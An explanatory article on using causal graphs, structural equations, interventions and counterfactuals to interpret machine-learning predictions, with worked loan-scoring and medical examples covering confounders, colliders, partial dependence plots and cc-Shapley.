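# Explaining machine-learning predictions with causal graphs and counterfactuals

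## The basic ideas of causal graphs

Causal explanation of machine-learning predictions uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out why a trained model made a particular prediction. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past cases. It uses facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. Developers usually fit the function for accuracy alone, so it can rely on any pattern in the past cases, whether or not that pattern is causal. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have spent about a century developing tools to distinguish causation from correlation, and those tools also apply to trained models.

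Suppose that a loan model's scores rise with the applicant's education. The model may be using education itself, or income, which education tends to raise. Or it may be responding to something correlated with education but not caused by it, such as life in a prosperous region, where good schools and well-paid jobs are both easier to find. A chart of scores against education can look the same in all three cases. Some lenders do use such data. In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending in the United States, noted that the online platform Upstart considered education and employment history alongside credit score and income.

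The difference matters in law as well. American lenders may not put a "close proxy" for race, age or another protected trait into a credit model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of a law firm that monitored the company's model for three years, describes a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with the protected trait. The firm found that some inputs could predict quite well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but it found no evidence that this was why they were useful to the model. Measuring the correlation with age was much easier than determining why an input was useful, and Relman Colfax conceded that its tests could not conclusively show whether the model contained proxies.

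The trained function is called the predictor or the model, its inputs are features, and its output is the prediction. The outcome is the real-world quantity that the prediction is about, here repayment. A feature can be excellent for predicting the outcome even if changing that feature would not change the outcome. Yellow fingertips help to predict gum disease, as Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, but it is giving up smoking that may lower the risk.

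### Graphs, equations and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, missing arrows are the stronger assumptions, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be tiny.

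A graph leaves open how strong an influence is and what form it takes. A structural causal model fills this in with one equation per variable:

```
X = f_X(direct causes of X, U_X)
```

The noise term U_X stands for everything outside the model that affects X. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model as having four parts: the variables inside it, the noise terms, the equations, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine the other variables one after another, in the order of the arrows. So one setting of the noise terms represents one individual, and the distribution over them describes a population. Many authors also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. This is restrictive, because a common cause missing from the graph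 would make two of them dependent.

A structural equation looks like an ordinary regression, but it also describes what happens under an intervention. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. This removes every arrow into X from the graph and leaves the arrows out of X in place. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where X is their sum and Y their difference. If the sum is observed to be 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. If an observer instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, which is do(X = 2), the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

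All of this relies on the other equations staying the same, an assumption called autonomy or modularity. This assumption can fail. For example, Wang and colleagues note that giving patients a drug may change how they behave or how doctors measure their recovery, in which case the old equation for recovery no longer holds.

Causal graphs build on ideas older than machine learning. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams in 1921. Economists were writing structural equations by the 1940s, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold described an intervention as "wiping out" an equation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose do notation is now standard, combined equations and graphs in the 1990s. He credits a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes, where one slide showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

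### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Three variables are enough to show the patterns that cause most of the confusion.

```
confounder:   education <- prosperity -> income
mediator:     education -> income -> loan score
collider:     breakfast -> blood glucose <- diabetes
```

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither influences the other. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealthier and better-educated people tend to own more shelves and also to get more dental care, so social position produces the association, and buying shelves would not prevent gum disease.

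A mediator is a variable on the causal path from a cause to its effect. Education raises income, which raises the score, so part of education's effect on the score passes through income. An analyst who compares only applicants with equal incomes excludes that part, which is a mistake when estimating education's total effect but correct when estimating its effect apart from income.

Colliders are less intuitive. A collider is a variable that two others influence, and holding it fixed can create an association between its causes where none existed. In an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

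```
G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise
```

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, as 15 percent do. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the patient population. Now consider only patients whose reading is 135. For one who ate an average breakfast (C = 60), the probability of diabetes works out at about two in three. For one who ate a very large breakfast (C = 110) it is below one in a thousand, because the meal alone accounts for the reading. Martin and Haufe found that a standard method of scoring features, applied to data from this example, gives carbohydrate a negative score, as though a heavy breakfast protected against diabetes.

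Statistics alone cannot show which pattern produced the data. A chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C both make A and C independent once B is fixed, so the independences in the data are the same whether B is a mediator or a confounder. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* cites a demonstration in which confounding, mediation and a collider each produce the same regression coefficient. The arrows have to come from knowledge of the subject, from experiments, or from further assumptions.

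### A small loan model

For example, a hypothetical lender's model scores applicants on education E and income I. Regional prosperity R influences both but is not an input to the model.

```
E = R + U_E             education
I = 0.5E + R + U_I      income
f = E + 2I              the model's score
```

R, U_E and U_I are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero therefore represents the average applicant on every scale, and E = 1 means somewhat above-average education, not one year of school. The graph has five arrows: R → E, R → I, E → I, E → f and I → f.

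One applicant has E = 1 and I = 2. The score is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

Prosperity is a confounder of education and income, and income is a mediator between education and the score. Income is also a collider, because education and prosperity both point into it, so comparing applicants with equal incomes would distort the relation between education and prosperity. These labels describe a variable's position on a particular path, so one variable can have several of them.

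The equations for E and I describe the world, while the equation for f describes the predictor, and the lender can look it up. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, also separates the model being explained from the causal model of the world. The example does not include the outcome, which is whether the applicant repays, so we cannot yet infer anything about repayment from a score of 5, which is only the output of the lender's formula.

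### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Each can be put to the applicant above.

| Level | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | Knowing only that the applicant has E = 1, what score should one expect? | average f among applicants with E = 1 |
| Doing (intervention) | If a scheme set education to 2 for every applicant, this one included, what would the average score be? | average f under do(E = 2) |
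| Imagining otherwise (counterfactual) | This applicant has E = 1, I = 2 and a score of 5. What would the same applicant have scored with E = 2? | f under do(E = 2), given that E = 1 and I = 2 in fact |

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) notes that ordinary supervised learning counts as seeing, because the fitted model relies on correlations in data collected without intervention.

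Observing who takes a treatment and intervening to give it can lead to opposite conclusions about its effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe a drug to those who show it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. In the records, 74 percent of treated patients live, compared with 32 percent of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients are resistant. But if everyone took the drug, 25 percent would live, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it.

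The difference between doing and imagining is easier to miss. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, and calling tails would have won you $10,000. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on predicting individual counterfactuals, starts from the point that even accurate predictions about interventions do not generally determine what would have happened to a particular individual. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher level.

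Requests for an explanation are often counterfactual questions, which belong to the top level, even when they aren't worded that way. Karimi classifies "How can I change my loan rejection?" as counterfactual because it concerns one person and one decision. This classification is useful even without his further claim that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering every question about data, models and decisions. The sufficiency claim is less striking than it sounds, because he defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model.

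### Three steps to a counterfactual

Given a full structural causal model, a counterfactual has a recipe. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets it out for any evidence e and any change X = x:

1. Infer the noise (he calls this abduction). Update the distribution of the noise terms in light of e, from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Change the equation (action). Replace the equation for X with the constant x.
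3. Recompute (prediction). Run the altered equations with the updated noise and read off the quantity of interest.

In the invented drug population, these steps can be used to work out how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. The first step is to infer the noise. Before any evidence, a patient has a 25 percent chance of being resistant, but among those who went untreated and died the chance is only about 2 percent. The next step is to replace the doctors' prescribing habits with a rule that everyone takes the drug. Only resistant patients survive on the drug, so about 2 percent of this group would have lived. The interventional figure of 25 percent would have been badly wrong for them. No experiment can check the answer, because it would require treating patients who have already died.

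The inference in step 1 ties the answer to the same individual, so a counterfactual is not a forecast of a second attempt. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a student who fails an exam, starts going to office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability has probably not changed, but sleep and stress may have. Both are part of the noise, all of which the recipe keeps fixed.

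### What "identifiable" means

Analysts rarely have the full equations, but they usually have records and, with luck, a graph that seems defensible. A causal quantity is identifiable if the records and graph are enough to compute it without the equations. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which age influences education, and both influence salary. To find what the average salary would be if everyone had education e, an analyst can take the average salary of people with education e at each age, then average those figures over the ages in the whole workforce. The records contain all the data this formula needs. The result is only as reliable as the graph, because a different graph over the same records could require a different formula.

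Other quantities have no such formula. Plečko and colleagues give a pair of models in which a feature X is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a second feature W depends on X, and the decision is favourable when W is at least 1. In the first model, W = X + U, where U is normally distributed noise centred on zero. In the second, W = U when X = 0 and W = 1 − U when X = 1. Because U is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount, both models produce the same distribution of records and the same results in any experiment that sets X. If a person with X = 0 and W = −0.8 had instead had X = 1, W would have been 0.2 in the first model, which means refusal, and 1.8 in the second, which means approval. Both models also have the same graph, so no amount of data on X and W can determine which answer is right for this person.

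In the loan example, the lender's records contain education and income but not regional prosperity, a common cause of both. Even the average effect of education on income is therefore not identifiable from the graph and those records.

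## Placing the trained model in the graph

The lender can find out exactly how the score depends on the education figure by changing that figure and running the formula again, as often as it likes. It cannot study how education affects income in the same way, because it does not control its applicants' education, and its records are not enough to settle the question.

An explanation can be about the model or about the world. Karimi classifies "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world, and a question about feature weights as one about the model. Much of the confusion over causal explanations comes from answering a question about one with facts about the other.

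### Two nodes for every feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, keep the systems apart by giving each feature two nodes in the graph. One node is the real property of the person or object, and the other is the number that goes into the model. For the loan example, the graph becomes:

```
prosperity     -> real education, real income
real education -> real income
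real education -> entered education -> score
real income    -> entered income    -> score
```

Normally the entered number equals the real one. An intervention on the entered education cuts only the arrow from real education to that entry. No arrow runs from one entry to another, so the entered income still comes from the applicant's real income. If someone types 2 instead of 1 for the education of the applicant with E = 1 and I = 2, the score rises from 5 to 6, and the entered income stays at 2.

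The same reasoning gives the average score when everyone's education entry is e:

```
average f under do(entered education = e) = average of f(e, I) over all applicants
```

Incomes keep their usual distribution in this average. With more inputs, the untouched ones would also keep their usual correlations with one another. The formula requires no causal knowledge except that the inputs determine the output. An analyst can use it without knowing whether education raises income or whether the two have a common cause.

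Looking up matching records instead can give a wrong answer about the model. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model outputs the first and ignores the second. Among records where the second feature is 1, the average output is 1, compared with one half overall, so the second feature appears to matter. Setting it to 1 while drawing the first from its usual distribution leaves the average at one half, which shows that the model ignores the second feature. Some versions of the Shapley value have the same problem as looking up records. However, the intervention produces combinations that never occur in the data, such as 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second. A more complicated model's response to such inputs may be of little practical interest.

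### Changing the person instead of the form

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) starts from a causal model of the real features and adds the prediction as one more variable, whose equation is the trained model f. Intervening on a feature then also changes the features it affects, and f computes its prediction from the updated values. For example, an applicant who gets more education may also earn more by the time the lender sees the application.

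In the loan example, if a clerk typed 2 as every applicant's education, the average score would be 2, because incomes would still average 0. If a scheme raised everyone's actual education to 2, the average income would rise to 1 and the average score to 4. An auditor checking how heavily the formula relies on the education field needs the first score. A lender planning for the scheme needs the second, but calculating it requires the equation for income, which the lender doesn't have.

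The model can also differ from the world in the direction of an effect. Loftus and colleagues simulate parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

```
F = 2P³ + noise
S = F − P² + noise
```

In this artificial data, higher parental income lowers salary when funding is held fixed. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, was then trained to predict salary from parental income and funding. With funding held fixed, its predictions rose with parental income, probably because the two variables rise together in the data, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The upward slope accurately describes the forest, but anyone who read it as the effect of parental income on salary would get the sign wrong.

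### Prediction and outcome

The outcome also needs its own node. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid, with symptoms among the inputs.

```
vaccination -> infection -> cough -> predicted infection
```

The model can use a cough to predict infection because infection causes coughing. Cough drops can change the prediction by suppressing the cough, but they don't change the infection, because the arrow runs from infection to cough. Vaccination acts earlier in the causal chain and can change both the prediction and the infection. König and colleagues call a favourable change in the prediction "acceptance" and a favourable change in the outcome "improvement". *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls actions that change the prediction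 but not the outcome "gaming".

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a similar case in lending. A bank grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and customers with more than a million in savings also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, so a model trained on the bank's records might predict approval for anyone who has one. Entering "yes" for the box could then change the model's prediction, but renting a box would not change the bank's decision. Raising savings to 45,001 would guarantee the loan.

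König and colleagues argue that someone contesting a decision needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, including any reliance on coughs, while someone who wants advice needs one that is faithful to the world. An institution that promises to honour predictions that people have gamed commits itself to wrong predictions, but if it makes no promise, people may waste their effort. If the model in the Covid example were retrained on data that included people who had treated their symptoms, taking cough drops would lead to a favourable prediction only for the small share of visitors who were already vaccinated.

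### The model as one mechanism among others

Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, turn this into a general rule for drawing graphs: the model is the mechanism that produces the prediction, and it goes in the larger graph like any other mechanism. In their example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. Changing the prescription entry can change the prediction, because the model may use the prescription as a clue. A graph of the medical facts alone would miss this effect if it were used for the predicted symptom, because it has no causal path from prescription to symptom.

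Their "predictive graph" allows only arrows from features to the prediction. This rules out both an influence of the prediction on its own inputs and a hidden common cause of a feature and the prediction. The second exclusion is where models differ most from the world. Regional prosperity can affect the loan score only through the two entries on the form, but it might affect repayment in many other ways, such as through the local job market. Hidden confounding can therefore invalidate a conclusion about repayment without invalidating one about the score.

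A feature is a direct cause of the prediction if setting it can change the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Chen and Bhatia also give algorithms for finding such features from data when nobody can inspect the model.

The ban on arrows from the prediction back to the features is reasonable for a single run, but over a longer period people respond to the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. This makes the model less accurate, and once the lender retrains it, the trick may stop working. A graph can represent this feedback without a loop if each round of applications has its own nodes.

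### When an input's effect matches a real one

Under some conditions, changing a model's input does reveal a cause of the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simple measure for yes-or-no features. They switch one feature from 0 to 1, hold the others constant, record the change in the predicted probability, and average over a dataset. They prove that the result is non-zero for exactly those features that are direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

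- the data leave out no relevant variable;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the true probabilities of the outcome, given the features, exactly;
- every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, and not, say, two influences that happen to cancel out.

The Covid model fails the second condition, because coughing is an effect of infection. The first condition rarely holds outside a simulation, so Cheng and colleagues relax it. They allow a direct cause to be missing if the data include one of its own causes or effects, which they accept as a substitute.

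The relaxed version is generous in accepting substitutes for unrecorded direct causes. Cheng and colleagues mention a model that predicts more drownings when ice cream sales are higher. If hot weather is an unrecorded direct cause of drownings, ice cream sales would count as an acceptable substitute because they are an effect of hot weather, even though banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings. The relaxed version also accepts some features that are neither causes nor substitutes. Checking whether a feature is independent of the outcome removes only some of these false positives. If a missing direct cause has no recorded substitute, Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal reading altogether.

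Their result is about which features are causes. To estimate the size of an effect, analysts often use a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one input varies and the others keep their recorded values. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a condition from Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie under which such a plot estimates a causal effect: the other inputs must satisfy the "back-door criterion". Roughly, they must block every non-causal path between the feature and the outcome, and none of them may be an effect of the feature. Education in the loan model does not meet this condition, because it influences income, which is one of the other inputs.

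### Is the dependence causal at all?

All these graphs treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. Buijsman objects in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that models are mathematical abstractions, which have no causes or effects. People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the function, whichever computer it runs on. He adds that software in general is a specification, distinct from any particular run of it. On this view, entries of 1 and 2 don't cause a score of 5, just as 2 + 2 doesn't cause 4.

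The usual reply comes from interventionism, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, which holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to Y's other causes. Buijsman concedes that changes to a model's input can satisfy all of Woodward's conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them. He therefore accepts structural equations and counterfactuals as tools for explaining models, and rejects only the causal label.

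Buijsman still has to explain why the inputs explain the output and not the reverse. Causation runs in one direction, but an equation can be solved in either. For example, given a score of 5 and an income of 2, education must be 1. Algorithms that search for the smallest input change that gives a desired output also work backwards from the output. He answers that any computer running the model needs the inputs before it can produce the output, and that overwriting the output would not change the inputs.

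This answer takes the arrow's direction from physical runs of the model, which Buijsman agrees are causal processes. The disagreement therefore seems to be about what a node stands for. If "score" means the number that appeared on a loan officer's screen one afternoon, typing in the application helped cause it, and Buijsman can accept this. If it means the value of a function, the arrow stands for mathematical dependence, though the calculations are the same in both cases.

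His objection has more force for facts that do not depend on any particular run. For example, three common statistical definitions of fairness provably cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. This theorem helps explain why a model that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, but there is no input to change and no order of execution to determine a direction.

### How people read explanations of a model

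In experiments, explanations of a model have changed what people believe about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also saw a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The other factors included an advanced degree and expensive haircuts. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

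People who saw the explanations recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). They did not rate the factors as significantly better or worse predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did (p = 0.36), so stronger belief in the factors' predictive power does not seem to explain the difference in advice. The explanations made no significant difference to advice about education or about working in the private or public sector, where ratings were already high. The overall effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3 percent of the variation.

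A second experiment with 271 people found the same pattern and tested a remedy. Half the participants read a note about the difference between correlation and causation. For the explanation group, the note warned that the system learns correlations and that its explanations describe them. The note lowered that group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw a prediction without an explanation. Both experiments used an invented system and a single topic. Participants also saw each explanation just before giving their advice, so some may have taken it as a hint about the expected answer.

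Researchers make the same inference. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for scoring how much each feature contributes to a prediction. In 42.5 percent of the studies, the researchers treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome. The rate was 16.1 percent among the 56 studies in leading journals, which implies about 54 percent among the rest. These figures include claims about association as well as causal claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes typical claims from applied papers, such as that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

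In their review, Wang, Ragodos and their co-authors also tested how often such readings would be right, using 81 simulated datasets in which they knew the true relationships. The scores often gave the right direction and ranking of effects on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Of the data's characteristics, correlation between features contributed most to the errors. Models with nearly identical accuracy could also produce very different scores, and wide disagreement among them was a useful sign that the scores might be wrong. The researchers recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses about the world and testing these by other methods.

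## Removing the influence of confounders

In the loan example, applicants with one more unit of education score 3 points higher on average. But giving every applicant one more unit would raise the average score by only 2 points. The extra point comes from regional prosperity R, which raises both education and income.

Prosperity and the noise term U_E account for equal shares of the variation in education, so applicants with E = 1 come from regions with an average prosperity of R = 0.5. Their average income is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1, which gives an average score of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If the scheme sets E = 1 for everyone, average prosperity stays at 0 and the average score is 2.

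An analyst who knew how prosperous each applicant's region was could find the 2 without running the scheme. Among applicants from regions with the same prosperity r, the average score is e + 2(0.5e + r) = 2e + 2r, which rises by 2 per unit of education whatever r is. The remaining step is to average over the prosperity of all applicants:

```
average f under do(E = e)
  = sum over r of  P(R = r) × (average f among applicants with E = e and R = r)
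  = 2e + 2 × (average R)
  = 2e
```

This is the adjustment formula. For a continuous variable such as R, the sum becomes an integral. The weights P(R = r) are shares of all applicants. If the analyst used the shares among applicants with education e instead, the average R would be e/2, and the result would be 3e again.

### The back-door criterion

The formula gives the right answer only with a suitable set of adjustment variables. Judea Pearl published a test for suitability, the back-door criterion, in 1993. A back-door path from X to Y is a sequence of connected arrows, pointing in any direction, that starts with an arrow into X. As Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, state the criterion, a set of variables C is suitable if:

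1. no variable in C is an effect of X, direct or indirect;
2. C blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

A set of variables C blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there. C also blocks a path that has a collider if C contains neither the collider nor any of its effects.

Education has one back-door path to the score: education ← prosperity → income → score. Adjusting for prosperity blocks this path. Adjusting for income would block it too, but income is an effect of education, so it fails the first condition of the back-door criterion.

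The back-door paths from income to the score are income ← education → score and income ← prosperity → education → score. Adjusting for education blocks both, and education is not an effect of income, so the lender can find income's effect from its own records even though they omit prosperity. Analysts therefore do not always have to measure every common cause. Across all applicants, the score rises by about 2.6 per unit of income, but among applicants with equal education it rises by 2, which is the causal effect.

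It might seem safe to adjust for everything that comes before X, but Zhao and Hastie give a graph in which one variable is a confounder on one path and a collider on another:

```
X <- C -> Y
X <- A -> C <- B -> Y
```

Adjusting for C blocks the upper path but opens the lower one. Also adjusting for A or B blocks the lower path again. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a similar graph.

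### When predictions can be confounded

Anyone who can run the model on inputs of their choice doesn't need to adjust for confounders to find out how it responds to a particular input. Zhao (2024), in the talk *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, points out that the main assumption behind adjustment, the absence of unmeasured confounders, then holds automatically, because the model computes its output only from its inputs.

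An outside auditor may have only a log of past inputs and predictions. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) propose a method for this situation in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*. It applies to yes-or-no features and predictions. An algorithm searches the log for the features that directly influence the prediction. The method then compares cases that differ in one of these features and agree on the others. Li and colleagues assume that the log includes every common cause of the variables in it.

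An auditor could find the effect of the education entry from a log of the loan model that records education, income and score. Among applicants with equal incomes, the score rises by 1 per unit of education, as it does when someone changes the entry. Without the income column, the auditor would see only the rise of 3, which is neither the effect of the entry nor the effect of real education.

Confounding can also arise when the feature of interest is not an input. Suppose people in prosperous regions are more likely to own cars. Car owners would then have higher average scores, even though the application form does not ask about cars. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, raise this problem for image classifiers, where people want explanations in terms of things they can name rather than pixels.

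### Partial dependence plots

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. Each point on its curve comes from writing one value x of a feature into every record, running the model and averaging the predictions:

```
PD(x) = average over all records i of  f(x, other features of record i)
```

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for a partial dependence curve is also the adjustment formula, with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. The adjustment formula takes the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, then averages it over everyone's other features. An accurate model's predictions are close to those average outcomes. The curve therefore shows a feature's effect on the real outcome only if the model is accurate and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, which takes knowledge of the subject to establish.

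One plot of a model can match the effect of a real-world change while another plot of the same model does not. In the income plot, the loan score rises by 2 per unit, which is also the effect of real income. In the education plot, the score rises by 1 per unit, which is the effect of changing only the education entry on the form. The effect of real education is 2.

Zhao and Hastie tried the idea on 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable. They treated the other 57 variables as possible confounders, reasoning that editors usually settle the title after most other features of an article are fixed. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles got more shares, with differences of up to 30 percent, but in the partial dependence plot the differences were no more than 10 percent.

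Zhao and Hastie also looked at air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston, assuming that pollution does not affect the other recorded features. In plots from three kinds of model, prices hardly changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then dropped. The economists who collected the data had assumed a smooth relationship. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal. The similarity of the plots does not settle this, because all three models were trained on the same columns and would share the error if a confounder were missing. In a dataset on cars, three models differed on the direction of acceleration's small effect on fuel economy.

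A flat plot can also hide a feature's influence. In an example from Zhao's talk, two features are each +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and the model outputs the second. The plot for the first feature is flat because changing only that input doesn't affect the output. But suppose the second feature is produced by multiplying the first by another random sign. Changing the first feature in the world would then change the second and reverse every prediction. Half the predictions would go up and half down, so even a correctly adjusted average effect would be zero. The data would look the same whether or not the first feature had this influence.

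### Adjusting for too much

It is tempting to hold everything else equal, but in the loan example this removes part of the effect as well as the confounding.

| Applicants compared | Rise in score per unit of education |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 3 |
| Those from equally prosperous regions | 2 |
| Those with equal incomes | 1 |

The last comparison correctly describes the education entry but understates what the scheme would achieve.

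Adjusting for a mediator can also create a false association (*An introduction to Causal Modelling*, 2025). Suppose education were allocated by lottery, so that it no longer depended on prosperity. Among applicants with equal incomes, the better educated would then tend to come from poorer regions, because something must have offset the extra income from their education. With the income equation unchanged, the difference would be a quarter of a unit of prosperity for each unit of education. This would not affect the score, which depends only on education and income. But if prosperity also helped people to repay, comparing applicants with equal incomes would understate even the part of education's effect on repayment that doesn't go through income.

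Holding a mediator fixed can reverse the sign of an effect. In the simulation by Loftus and colleagues, salary falls as parental income P rises if school funding is held fixed. When funding responds to parental income, the average salary is 2P³ − P², which rises with P once P exceeds one third. The Boston data contain a similar reversal. House prices are higher further from the city's employment centres, but when Zhao and Hastie held the other features fixed, their model's predicted prices fell with distance, with most of the fall very close to the centres. They suggest that people will pay more to live near the centre when other factors are equal, but that factors such as crime usually differ.

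### Colliders and suppressor variables

In the breakfast example of Martin and Haufe, the collider is the glucose reading G, which equals 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise. From this equation, they derive the best possible prediction of diabetes from G and carbohydrate intake C:

```
P(diabetes | G, C) ≈ σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109))
```

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to one half. The formula subtracts 0.4C, the part of the glucose reading that breakfast explains, and compares the rest with 109. The rest would average 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it. The threshold of 109 is slightly above the midpoint of these averages because only 15 percent of patients have diabetes. At a given glucose reading, 10 more units of carbohydrate divide the odds of diabetes by about five.

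Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor variable here. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to determine whether a reading is high.

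Many explanation methods assign importance to suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a problem with two features. One feature is the true class, +1 or −1, plus noise. The other, the suppressor, is only noise, but it correlates with the noise in the first. If the correlation is c and the noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. In one of the settings they plot, the suppressor's weight is about as large as that of the informative feature. Partial dependence plots, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance (the drop in accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled) all gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

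Some methods gave it exactly zero. One is the marginal plot, which shows the average prediction among cases that actually have a given feature value. Another, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Both account for how features vary together in the data.

The marginal plot is still not a safe replacement for partial dependence, because it avoids one kind of false credit but introduces another. In the loan model, its slope for education is 3 because it includes the influence of prosperity. In the example by Janzing and colleagues with two identical features, it also credits the feature that the model does not use.

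### Setting the other features instead of observing them

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), changes the way Shapley values treat the other features. A Shapley value averages what a feature adds to a prediction over the orders in which features can be revealed. In the version they start from, the features already revealed, S, are observed values. In cc-Shapley they are values set by intervention:

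```
ordinary:    gain(X, S) = average Y given X and S      − average Y given S
cc-Shapley:  gain(X, S) = average Y given X and do(S)  − average Y given do(S)

score of X = sum over all sets S of other features of  w(S) × gain(X, S)
w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!
```

Here Y is the outcome, n is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before X in a random ordering of the features. With two features, S is either empty or contains only the other feature, and each case has weight one half.

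Setting a variable removes the arrows into it, so it can no longer act as a collider. If someone sets the glucose reading to 135, the reading carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, and knowing carbohydrate intake does not improve the prediction.

Consider a patient with a reading of 135 after a breakfast with 110 units of carbohydrate. The probability of diabetes is 15 percent before any measurement, about 37 percent given the reading alone, and close to zero given both measurements. The scores, in percentage points, work out as follows:

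| | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | −18.4 | +3.5 | −14.9 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

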